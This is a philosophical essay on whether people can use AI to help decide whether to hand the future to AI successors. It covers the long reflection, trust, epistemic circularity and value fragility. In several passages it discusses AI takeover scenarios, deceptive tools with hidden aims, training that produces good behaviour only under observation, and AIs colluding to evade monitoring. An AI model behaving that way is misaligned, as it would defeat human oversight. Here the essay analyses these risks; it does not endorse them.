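# Trusting AI to Help Us Deliberate and Trusting AI to Succeed Us

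## What is the circularity, and what decision is at stake?

Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that AI systems might, or even should, take over from humanity in directing the long-run future. A civilization of AI systems that did so would be a *successor civilization*. Other writers, mostly philosophers, hold that humanity should spend a long time working out what is worth doing before it takes any step that large, since it may get only one try. Many of them expect AI to help with this thinking. *The circularity* is the objection that using AI to reflect on whether to trust AI successors assumes the trust that people hoped to establish.

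### The proposal that AI should succeed humanity

The most radical supporters of a handover are called "AI successionists". Émile Torres, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines them as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humans went extinct. They argue that AIs could become morally better than humans, and that it would then be wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values. Torres, a philosopher who criticizes such views, finds the label too narrow because many people who want something posthuman to replace our species reject a handover to AI. They want the replacement to be a transformed version of themselves, such as an uploaded mind.

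Successionists meet resistance even at their own events. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", where former US congressman Brad Carson protested that AI could be "just a tool for us".

Milder versions of the idea leave humans alive but no longer in charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco count yielding control to a benevolent AI among the better outcomes. Someone who builds AI at one of the big labs told Teslo that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other. Her report is an impression formed after three weeks of living in the city, not a survey.

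### Why there might be no way back

Political decisions can usually be reversed, as when a later parliament repeals a law. The worry about AI succession is that there might be no later parliament with the power to reverse the decision to allow it.

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could allow one group's values to persist for as long as civilization does. He calls this value lock-in. Because an AGI would be software, it could make almost perfect back-ups of itself, move to new machines when the old ones wore out, and never age. If a group with such systems came to dominate the world, no rival values would be left to displace the ones it had given them.

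The economist Robin Hanson disputes the mechanism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the book. Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values change all the time. Software doesn't age either, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". For values to become permanent, some power would have to keep its own values fixed and impose them everywhere. Hanson can see this happening only if a single AI very quickly outgrows everyone else, and thinks that unlikely.

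This is a fair objection to the claim that one set of values could last forever, but a weaker one to the claim that humans could not reverse the handover. Even if a successor's values drifted for a million years, humans still could not take back control, and the drift might make matters worse.

Suppose an assembly representing all of humanity must vote on whether to license a self-governing AI civilization beyond Earth. Under the licence, a population of AI systems would settle other worlds, write its own laws, make more of its own kind and send out further settlements. The assembly can refuse or delay until the first ships leave, after which no human institution could catch up with them or change their course. The members are not specialists, so they use an AI tool to study the evidence, which ranges from rocket engineering to the ethics of creating new minds. The tool summarizes submissions,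 builds the best case for each side and points out where a member's stated principles conflict, but it has no vote and cannot issue the licence.

The example is less remote than it sounds. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a post that Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Humanity is the bootloader here.)

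### The long reflection

The best-known answer to how an assembly should prepare for a vote like that comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. *What is existential security* quotes his strategy for humanity, which has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then begins the *long reflection*, in which it works out what kind of future it wants. It sets about achieving its potential only in the third phase.

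In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives the reflection the ambitious goal of finding a "final answer" to which future would be best. If moral questions have true answers, the final answer is the true one. If they do not, it is the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reason cannot resolve some disputes, the aim becomes the best available settlement between the remaining views. Ord guesses that this goal would justify "centuries (or more)" of reflection before any major irreversible change.

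MacAskill's version in *What We Owe the Future* is close to this. He describes a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a flourishing society would be before they lock in values or settle other star systems. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggested this debate might take tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once said perhaps a million.

The case for waiting so long rests on past moral errors. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes 2018 interviews in which MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. People today probably hold views just as bad without noticing. The delay is a small loss compared with that risk, because humanity or its descendants might last for billions of years, and ten thousand years is only one hundred-thousandth of a billion.

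Critics doubt that the phases can come in Ord's order. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* records the objection that humanity could hardly remove nearly all existential risk without making large, irreversible decisions about global governance or space settlement, which are the decisions that the reflection was meant to postpone. Hanson adds that any central power strong enough to protect the reflection could itself freeze values in place. Both objections concern whether humanity could arrange a long reflection, so neither gives the assembly a reason to vote sooner on a licence it can never withdraw.

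### What AI would do in the reflection

In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill already thought the best approach would be for AI systems to do moral philosophy, offering arguments and perhaps creating new kinds of moral experience for people to learn from, while people still judged what was right and wrong. As an alternative, he suggested moving decisions from humans to AI gradually, perhaps over a very long time. He rejected the shortcut of telling a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it, calling this "quite a reckless thing to do" because it would close off options.

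Later writers gave AI more to do. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, co-written by MacAskill, describes a world in which reflection need not take millennia, because each person could run billions of reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought from a different starting point. The essay suggests that people would probably still reach different conclusions, since they would begin from different values and might choose AI advisers with different training. Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) equates the long reflection with a democratic reflective process "aided by advanced AI".

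Ord has since made clear that he did not mean this. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by Wei Dai (2026), argues that humans are too flawed as thinkers to build powerful AI safely and need a long period of self-correction first. Dai asked whether the long reflection was supposed to come before or after artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every field. Ord replied in the comments that he had pictured it coming before, partly because humanity does not have to accept the risk of getting to superintelligence at all. In a well-managed world, he wrote, people would instead develop "narrower and safer tools", such as Wikipedia, theorem provers (software that finds or checks formal proofs) and Mathematica (a program for doing mathematics).

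Ord also clarified that the reflection would delay radical technologies and choices, correcting a common reading of the proposal as a ban on all new technology until the reflection was over. His two examples were superintelligence and the spread of humanity through the galaxy, and the assembly's licence combines them.

Ord added that he thought MacAskill had also pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence. That does not fit well with the 2018 interviews, in which MacAskill described a society with "basically vast intelligence compared to what we have now" and imagined obedient AIs running the economy while people considered what to value. When the interviewer laid out a sequence in which technical control of AGI, and perhaps of superintelligence, came before the reflection, MacAskill agreed that "then comes the million years of philosophy". His more recent work suggests even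 more strongly that the reflection would follow superintelligence. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one possible form of a broader goal, a society on track for a near-best future, and proposes that goal as a guide for the transition to superintelligence.

The phrase "long reflection" covers at least two plans. In Ord's, people reflect for thousands of years with the help of limited software. In the other, very capable AI does much of the reflecting and may finish quickly. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* (2024) takes a position between them. Cotton-Barratt wants AI that makes many people wiser and better at coordinating, including AI that automates some philosophical progress. Those people might later choose to hand control to a single AI system, but good reflection would already be under way by then.

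### The circularity, premise by premise

The objection can now take the form of an argument.

1. Humanity should not decide whether to hand the future to an AI successor until it has reflected adequately on the question.
2. Humanity cannot reflect adequately on the question without help from AI.
3. To use AI's help in this way, people must already trust AI.
4. Whether people can trust AI is one of the things the reflection has to settle.

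If all four are true, and "trust" means the same thing throughout, humanity cannot begin the reflection until it has a result that only the reflection can supply. The assembly could not consult its tool until it had answered the question it wanted the tool's help with.

The first premise applies the idea of the long reflection to succession, and not everyone accepts it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would have humans test the successors and then leave much of the moral reflection to them.

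The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Ord is optimistic because people made three thousand years of moral progress without AI, often under terrible conditions. He thinks humanity should succeed if the traps are removed and the process has enough time. If the assembly had thousands of years, its AI tool would be only a convenience. There are two reasons to think the assembly would need AI. First, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in the Forethought essay, speculates that the human brain may be badly suited to philosophy, so that the most celebrated philosophers resemble dogs walking on their hind legs. Extra centuries would not fix that. Second, the assembly may not have that long. Will Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, thinks key decisions across society could soon pass from humans to machines. An assembly with ten years to decide and a vast amount of evidence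 to read might well find that it cannot do without AI. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible if time is short than if the assembly has as long as Ord describes.

### Two things that "trust" can mean

Premises 3 and 4 both use the word "trust", and nothing in the argument guarantees that they use it in the same sense.

Premise 3 is about what the assembly needs from its tool. A *deliberation tool* is an AI system that helps people reason about a question while leaving the decision to them. *AI as IA* (2025) compares two designs that philosophers have outlined, either of which would leave the vote with the assembly. In the design from Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, the AI is a moral adviser that works out what the user's own stated values imply. In the one from Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, the AI questions users, as Socrates did, so that they think harder for themselves.

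*Tool trust* is justified confidence that a deliberation tool's help on a given question is reliable enough for the use people make of it. It can vary from question to question. The members might have good grounds to trust the tool's summaries of engineering reports but none to trust its view on whether digital minds can suffer. It also depends on the use. A list of possible objections can contain some bad ones without doing much harm, because members will go through them one by one, but a bare recommendation on how to vote has to be more reliable.

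Premise 4 is about the civilization that would receive the licence. *Successor trust* is justified confidence that a successor's values and judgement are good enough to direct the future without human correction. Nobody can grant this trust one question at a time, because the successor will face questions that no human has thought of and will act on its own answers. Besides being clever and well informed, it has to want the right things, or at least be disposed to find out what they are.

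Both definitions require trust to be justified, so an assembly that merely felt sure of its tool, or of the future colonists, would have neither kind of trust.

Once the two senses of trust are separated, the argument is no longer obviously circular. The assembly needs tool trust to investigate whether successor trust is possible, and it might have the first without the second. How much the two differ depends a good deal on what kind of long reflection people have in mind. If the tool is a theorem prover, premise 3 requires very little trust, because members can rely on a checked proof without any opinion about the software's values. If the tool is a superintelligence that simulates a million years of moral thought and reports a verdict, no member can retrace the steps. An assembly that votes to follow that verdict relies on the system's values and judgement almost as completely as if it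 had handed over the decision.

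## Does the circle break if the two kinds of trust differ?

### Relying on a thing and trusting an agent

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them, and later writers applied the distinction to AI. Suppose shoppers learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food in the local shop. They may have to keep buying there, and they can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them. Baier argues that trust depends on another person's good will, whereas reliance can rest on habit, fear or some other motive. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

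On this view, trusting people means leaving them an opportunity to harm you and expecting that they will not take it. Baier also treated trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with C, where C is something A values and B has some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has broken the parents' trust, however good the intention, because they entrusted the babysitter only with the child's care.

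Writers on AI disagree about whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) argues that they can only rely on it, at least for AI built to do specific tasks. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting is predicting that the trusted party will do something, whatever their motive. The affective account adds Baier's requirement of good will, and the normative account adds a commitment that the trusted party ought to honour. Ryan argues that AI satisfies only the rational account, which he regards as a form of reliance. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, also held that people can only rely on machinery, but she allowed that they can trust agents, "natural or artificial". The disagreement also affects whether a machine can be called honest,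 because according to *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), it makes sense to call a system honest or dishonest only if there could be reasons to trust or distrust it.

The assembly can leave that dispute open. In Ryan's terms, tool trust is mostly reliance. Trust in a successor civilization differs on both of Baier's points. The successor will meet situations where nobody has seen it act, so people cannot count on its habits and must depend on something like its good will. And because C, the thing entrusted, is now everything, the successor could never overstep its charge as the babysitter did.

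The two kinds of trust do not divide neatly between tools and successors, though. A fuel gauge can break, but it cannot mislead the driver on purpose. If the assembly's tool had its own aims and could slant its summaries to serve them, the members would also be depending on it not wanting to slant them.

### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew a newer distinction in its 2026 draft *Types of Handoff to AIs*, which sorts cases by what people have put in an AI's power.

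In a *trust handoff*, people put AI systems in a position to seriously harm them if the systems chose to. A programmer does this on a small scale by letting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, write most of a program, since it could plant security holes that the programmer would not notice. *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario, describes a large-scale handoff. By September 2027, many thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 are helping to secure the network they run on, advising the company's leaders and designing their own replacement. Agent-4 appears loyal, but if it is not, it and its descendants could plausibly end up controlling the world.

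In a *decision handoff*, AI systems make the decisions, either officially or because the humans in charge approve whatever the systems suggest. The same programmer might stop thinking about how to organize the files and press "tab" to accept every suggestion. In the scenario, superintelligent systems that officially answer to a human committee negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterpart in July 2028. The committee does not object, because whenever it objected before, the systems patiently explained why it was wrong. The draft compares this arrangement to a child king with a grand vizier.

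The draft's analogy of a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive shows most clearly why the two kinds of trust should be kept apart. Some candidates might lie, scheme to get rivals off the board and one day refuse to be fired. Another candidate would do none of this and always obey orders, but has a different philosophy and a greater appetite for risk. The board could count on that person to leave when told to, but it might still be right not to hire them, because they could take the organization in a direction the board never intended.

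An AI like the honest candidate could be a good deliberation tool and a terrible successor. The assembly could ask it for the case against the licence and get a fair answer, even if it would run a new civilization in a way that no member could accept. The licence would permanently hand off both trust and decisions. Using the AI as a tool need not hand off either, as long as the members check what it tells them. If they stop checking, they have handed off trust, even though they still cast every vote.

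The draft predicts that this mistake will be common, and that powerful people will generally hand off trust too early and decisions too late. In the *AI 2027* ending where the AI takes over, chief executives and politicians keep giving orders, and the AI keeps obeying, for months after they have lost the ability to stop it. According to a reply in the comments, the distinction is meant partly to answer people who defend a risky plan by promising that a human will always make the important decisions.

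Another commenter found both categories unclear. The draft suggests that humanity might avoid a trust handoff altogether by having AIs watch one another, but it also describes a trust handoff in which diverse AIs monitor one another and could do harm only if they all colluded. The commenter could not see the difference. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers as a class could expropriate shareholders, but nobody would normally say that the owners had "handed off trust" to them. The commenter also worried that people might defend the weak claim that AIs running the economy could take over if they all conspired, and then argue as if they had established the strong claim that a very risky handoff is inevitable.

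In reply, the author conceded being "somewhat dissatisfied" with the proposed terms after the comparison with workers, and asked for alternatives. The author did not accept that the concepts were unfalsifiable, but agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure. The commenter suggested talking instead about how much oversight there is, and whether power sits with one AI or with many competing ones. That is probably a better way to measure how exposed people are, but it does not address the point about the chief executive, because an honest candidate can have the wrong values however one defines a handoff.

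### Why different claims can still form a circle

Even if the two kinds of trust differ, the circularity may be more than a confusion over a word, because two different things can still each depend on the other to be checked. A ruler and a table are different things, but if we can check the ruler only against the table and measure the table only with the ruler, we can't find out the length of either.

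Let T be the claim that the tool is reliable enough on the assembly's question, and S the claim that the successor's values are good enough. The assembly wants to establish T first, then use the tool to find out whether S is true. This plan is circular if every available ground for T includes S, because the assembly would then have to establish S before it could rely on the tool to assess S.

If T and S were the same claim, the tool would be useless. The members could rely on it only if they already had grounds for the claim, and then they would not need the tool. The difference between T and S therefore matters, but whether it is enough to break the circle depends on where the grounds for T come from.

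**T has independent grounds.** Suppose the AI settlers have run a trial settlement for ten years, and the assembly asks the tool to search its records for occasions when they broke their own laws. Members can check each incident the tool reports. To estimate how many it misses, their staff can plant fifty violations in a copy of the records and count how many it finds. If it finds forty-nine, and the planted violations resemble real ones, the members have good grounds for T. Those grounds don't depend on the successor's values, so the members can use the incidents the tool finds as evidence about S without circularity.

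**T and S rest on the same unverified premise.** Suppose a single company trained both the tool and the settlers by the same method, and both behaved well in every test. To infer T or S from those tests, the members need a further premise, P: the training method instils the values that a system shows in tests, and does not merely teach it to behave well when someone may be watching. T and S are still different claims, since one concerns the quality of advice and the other concerns fitness to rule, and neither supports the other. But if the members rely on the tool to judge whether P is true, their reasoning is circular, because they are using T to support P when T already depends on P.

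The tool's recommendation would give the members little evidence about P. Suppose they give P a 60% chance (the numbers here are invented). If P is true, the settlers have good values and the tool truthfully recommends the licence. If P is false, the tool and the settlers share a hidden aim, and the tool recommends the licence anyway. The members would hear the same recommendation in either case, so it should leave them at 60%. But a false P might make the tool erratic instead of deceptive. If it would then recommend the licence only half the time, a recommendation should raise the chance of P to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

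The members could escape this circle by finding other evidence about P. They might examine how the training changes a system internally, or consult a tool that someone else trained differently.

**The members could test T only against moral answers they do not have.** Suppose the question is whether ten trillion contented but nearly identical minds would make a better civilization than a billion varied ones. Another tool would not help, because to measure any tool's reliability on questions like this, the members would need to compare its answers with the right ones, which the long reflection was supposed to supply. S depends on the same missing answers, because nobody can tell whether a successor's values are good enough without some idea of what is good. T and S still differ, since a system could be an excellent moral philosopher and rule badly. But the members cannot justify either kind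 of trust unless a tool's success on questions they can check is evidence about its reliability on questions they cannot.

So the circularity can be real even if the two kinds of trust differ. A better claim is that the circularity arises when every available ground for trusting the tool on a question includes something that people were counting on the tool to establish. That could be S, a premise about training, or a set of moral answers. This claim applies to one question at a time. The assembly might face no circularity while its tool searches the settlement's records, but face it that afternoon when it asks the tool what the records show about the settlers' moral worth.

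### Are such circles always vicious?

The general problem is much older than AI. William Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gave it its modern name and used the human senses as his main example. To show that the senses are reliable, one could collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and count how many were true. Suppose 97% were. Someone must have used their senses to check, by looking at the window, a photograph of it, or an instrument. The argument is *epistemically* circular because anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on the senses in practice. It is not *logically* circular, as "p, therefore p" is, because its conclusion is not one of its premises.

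Alston thought that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. People who seem to see a goldfinch, and have no special reason for doubt, are justified in believing it is there without first needing a justified theory of eyesight. If that is right, and the senses are in fact reliable, the argument's premises are justified and can support its conclusion. The argument cannot convince people who doubt their senses, because they will doubt the premises too. Alston also thought that people can explicitly justify any belief as thoroughly as they like, but each justification relies on something they have not yet justified, so they can never justify all their beliefs this way.

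Many philosophers find this far too generous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that Alston himself later said the same could be said of gazing into a crystal ball. If the ball is reliable, its record, as read from the ball, will show that it is. Jonathan Vogel's example is a driver, Roxanne, who doesn't know whether her fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right on this occasion. After enough repetitions she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever looking in the tank. Almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge.

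The obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they believe it, leads back to a circle. They would need another source to find that out, and would have to check that one first too. Because they have only so many sources, they would eventually return to one they had already used. Ancient sceptics concluded that people should suspend judgement. Some philosophers, such as James Van Cleve, would rather accept a little circularity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found a completely satisfactory solution.

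Alston's defence suits sources that people have no special reason to doubt, but the assembly is investigating AI because its members already doubt it. The philosopher Michael Bergmann points out that circular reasoning cannot remove a doubt that someone already has. A man who suspects that his colour vision is faulty cannot resolve that doubt by checking his vision against the colours he sees. Similarly, members who suspect that P is false cannot resolve that doubt with a tool they can trust only if P is true.

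The missing moral answers are a harder problem, because humans lack them too. People can test their moral judgement only by using more of it. If this alone made a source worthless, it would also discredit the three thousand years of unaided moral progress that give Ord his confidence in the long reflection. The circle here comes from the subject rather than from the use of AI. AI still differs from human judgement because people can choose not to use it. They have no substitute for their own judgement, which they would need even to decide whether to defer to AI.

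### What a circular check can do

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that there is nothing especially wrong with asking a source about itself. If people do not know whether a source is reliable, they should be just as cautious about its answers on every other subject. His rule is that confidence in an answer should equal the source's *expected reliability*, which is an average of the possible levels of reliability, each weighted by how likely it is:

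ER = Σ Pr(reliability = r) × r

If the members think their tool is equally likely to be always right or just guessing on yes-or-no questions, its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, so they should be 75% confident in each answer. A hundred more answers do not raise that figure unless someone checks them, because counting unchecked answers as successes assumes they were correct, which was Roxanne's mistake. If the members instead think the tool is equally likely to be always right or always wrong, its expected reliability is 50% and they learn nothing from its answers.

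The rule holds only where a "yes" is no more suspect than a "no". That condition fails when we ask a tool whether to trust it, since a deceptive tool would always give the favourable answer. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" A knight will say yes. A knave will also say yes, since that is the wrong answer, and a fool will say yes half the time.

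Raymond would be wrong to conclude from a "yes" that he has met a knight, but the question is still slightly useful. If he began by giving each type a one-third chance, a "yes" should lower the chance of a fool to 20% and raise the chances of a knight and a knave to 40% each. A "no" would show that he has met a fool, because only a fool could give that answer. Asking a source about itself can therefore expose one that answers at random, but it cannot distinguish an honest source from a consistent liar.

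According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman makes a similar point about eyesight. If eyesight were randomly unreliable, it would give people many contradictory beliefs, and they would notice. The encyclopedia's objection is that eyesight might instead mislead people systematically, and they would still believe it was reliable.

This gives the assembly a way to check the tool even on questions where members have no right answers to compare its answers with. Members can put one moral question to several copies of the tool in different words, or ask what a principle implies in two cases that differ only in who benefits. If the answers contradict each other, members can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which. Matthias Steup defends this kind of scrutiny in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*. He thinks that when a witness has given a rich body of testimony,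 people can use it critically to judge how reliable the witness is. He still thinks it foolish to confirm a crystal ball by consulting it, and dogmatic to call a witness reliable only because the witness claims to be.

Such checks are much better at disqualifying a tool than at approving one. A tool with coherent but wrong values would pass them, and so would one that had absorbed the members' own prejudices, which the members might even find unusually wise. A thousand consistent answers should reassure the members a good deal if they were worried about careless or random mistakes, but very little if they were worried that the tool was consistently wrong.

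## What must be true of a successor before the future is handed to it?

The assembly's claim S was that the successor's values are good enough, and people disagree widely about how good they must be. The strictest view is that a successor must want exactly what humanity would want after ideal reflection, and the loosest is that it need only be smarter than we are.

### The sovereign standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, gives the strict answer. He imagines a "Sovereign", an AI that wants exactly what we would want if we had reflected properly. It would therefore be "safe to let optimize all the future galaxies", even though it would ignore any human who tried to stop it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this answer in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*.

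A *sovereign AI* is one whose values people trust so fully that they let it shape the future without accepting correction. The assembly's licence would put the settlers in this position, whatever the assembly calls them. The standard applies only to sovereign AIs. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that an AI built to follow instructions safely can tolerate much more error.

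A successor's error would last because nothing would correct it, but that doesn't explain why a small error would matter much. A chess club, for example, can function well under a president with slightly odd priorities. Yudkowsky argues that a successor would be different because of *value fragility*, the claim that strongly optimizing for slightly wrong values produces a future with little value.

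### Why a small error might cost everything

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one part of human values. A civilization without boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. If its members did not care about contact with reality, they might spend their lives inside pleasant illusions. If they did not care about consciousness, they might build a splendid civilization with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

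Carlsmith reconstructs the general argument behind these examples, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Over the options that people ordinarily face, the right values and slightly wrong ones mostly agree.
2. An agent with little power can choose only among those options, so what it likes best will usually be good.
3. A very powerful agent can search a far larger range of options, including arrangements of matter that nobody has ever seen. Over that range the agreement breaks down.
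4. The option that scores highest on the wrong values is then no better, by the right ones, than an option picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

The harm done by the settlers' flawed values depends on how much power they have. Suppose, for example, that they have 100 units of resources to divide between making their citizens happy and making them different from one another, and the true value of the result is the first amount multiplied by the second. The best division is 50 and 50, worth 2,500. But these settlers care only about happiness. If they start from the even division and can move just five units, they will end up with 55 and 45, worth 2,475, or 99% of the best. If they can move everything, they will spend all 100 units on happiness, and the result will be worth nothing. Their values are the same in both cases, but a trial settlement on a small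 budget would show the assembly only the 1% loss.

But the kind of error matters as much as the amount of power. Suppose the settlers value both things but give happiness one and a half times as much weight as variety. However powerful they were, they would spend 60 units on happiness and 40 on variety, and their civilization would be worth 2,400, or 96% of the best. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific ways of being "slightly different". In all of them, an ingredient is missing altogether. Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim that even a small change to an exact specification of worthwhile happiness would make value fall off rapidly. Carlsmith does not regard the argument as conclusive, because its defenders would need to say much more about when and why the agreement in step 1 breaks down.

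### How much a pleasant future could miss

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) raises a similar worry without assuming that a single AI takes charge. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from that series, he and Fin Moorhouse describe what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings suffer little. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much of the best feasible future such a world would achieve.

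They use gambles to make "how much" precise. A future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. By this measure, a world could be delightful and still score very low. The common-sense utopia might be confined to one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy. Its people might own digital minds that do not suffer but could have lived far better lives. They might have the wrong theory of what makes a life go well. Today it hardly matters whether wellbeing consists of pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or things like knowledge and friendship, because money, health and education promote all three. But a civilization that could design its own members would have to choose which of these theories to follow.

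MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these considerations may multiply instead of adding up. In one example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six dimensions. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. They also imagine futures with five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the scores are multiplied, a future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034. That is about 7% of the value of a future better than 999 in every thousand, which is worth about 0.48.

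If the dimensions added up instead, the future with six scores would keep 78% of its possible value, and one blind spot would do only minor damage. The essay's case for multiplying rests partly on an analogy with individual lives. Someone who has friends, money and work they love, but also severe depression, may have a life closer to an ordinary one than to the best ones. The analogy is persuasive for depression, which spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but less so for a civilization with too little variety, whose members may still enjoy everything else.

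MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that anyone who accepts this conclusion should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Hoping for that gamble would not entitle anyone to take it on everyone's behalf. They say the conclusion did not seem obvious to them at first, but they came to accept it because they found it surprisingly hard to state a plausible moral view on which near-best futures are easy to reach.

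### Many small lives or a few large ones

Their clearest case comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse, even if the person living it is glad to be alive. For n people who each have welfare w, and a critical level c, the two formulas are:

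total view: n × w

critical-level view: n × (w − c)

Suppose the settlers could use the same resources to support either a billion people with magnificent lives (welfare 100) or ten trillion people with lives barely worth living (welfare 1). Let the critical level be 10.

| | One billion lives at welfare 100 | Ten trillion lives at welfare 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 billion | 10 trillion |
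| Critical-level view | 90 billion | −90 trillion |

The small civilization achieves 1% of what the large one would on the total view, but on the critical-level view it is the better choice, and the large one is far worse than an empty universe. Bentham's Bulldog uses the same two views to show how much value a moral mistake could lose, and also puts the critical-level ideal at around 1% of what a totalist could hope for.

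The two views conflict only if we assume that, with the technology available, a given stock of resources yields the most welfare when spread over a great many meagre lives. If supporting a magnificent life took no more resources than supporting a meagre one, both views would recommend magnificent lives.

Where the clash does arise, the settlers could not resolve it by dividing the resources equally. On the total view, an equal split would secure about half of the possible value. On the critical-level view, the magnificent half would contribute 45 billion and the meagre half minus 45 trillion, so the result would still be a catastrophe. A critical-level theorist could accept only a compromise that keeps everyone's welfare above the critical level, and with only these two options, that leaves the totalist with 1% of the possible value.

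Settlers who sincerely believed the total view could be honest and gentle, treat humans well for centuries, and then, without malice, do what a critical-level theorist would consider the worst thing that had ever happened. Their earlier behaviour might give no warning, because the two views agree in everyday cases, such as curing diseases and feeding the hungry. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map.

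### The same worry about humans

Carlsmith's main point is that the argument for value fragility applies to humans too, since none of its steps is specific to machines. The argument therefore does not by itself show that humans should keep the future for themselves.

Some of his friends hold moral views that would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or life inside a pleasant illusion. By Yudkowsky's standard, giving them control of the galaxies would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, have similar brains and ways of thinking, and even read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer to leave it empty. Ordinary selfishness causes the same problem, because each person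 wants good things for themselves.

Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI's values might go wrong also fits people. Failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects its bad goals. An AI that reflects on its goals could therefore settle on any of a vast number of consistent sets of values. Carlsmith asks which part of this does not apply to humans, who also start from different values and make them more consistent over time. Humans might all converge on similar values if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a strong empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

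Anyone who took the argument to its limit would conclude that only their own values could produce a good future, and would have to worry that a book or a love affair might change those values slightly. Carlsmith does not believe this, and thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal. But the argument leaves defenders of human rule with a dilemma. Some AI successors might also be good enough if value is less fragile than Yudkowsky thinks, and if it is as fragile as he thinks, keeping humans in charge does not secure a good future either.

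No one person controls everything in human society, and a sovereign AI would remove that safeguard. Carlsmith suggests that the problem is partly one of the balance of power, because people have never depended on sharing exactly the same values. Laws and checks let them live together without having to learn what their neighbours would do with absolute power. A commenter on the essay adds that population growth keeps bringing in people who do not share our values, yet hardly anyone would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion for that reason.

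Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from this, because a thousand rival AIs, each devoted to making a different office supply, would not produce a good civilization by keeping one another in check. Agents with good values need enough power to protect what they care about, but they do not need all of it. The assembly can meet that condition much more easily than it can find a population of settlers whose values are exactly right.

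### Are human values the right standard?

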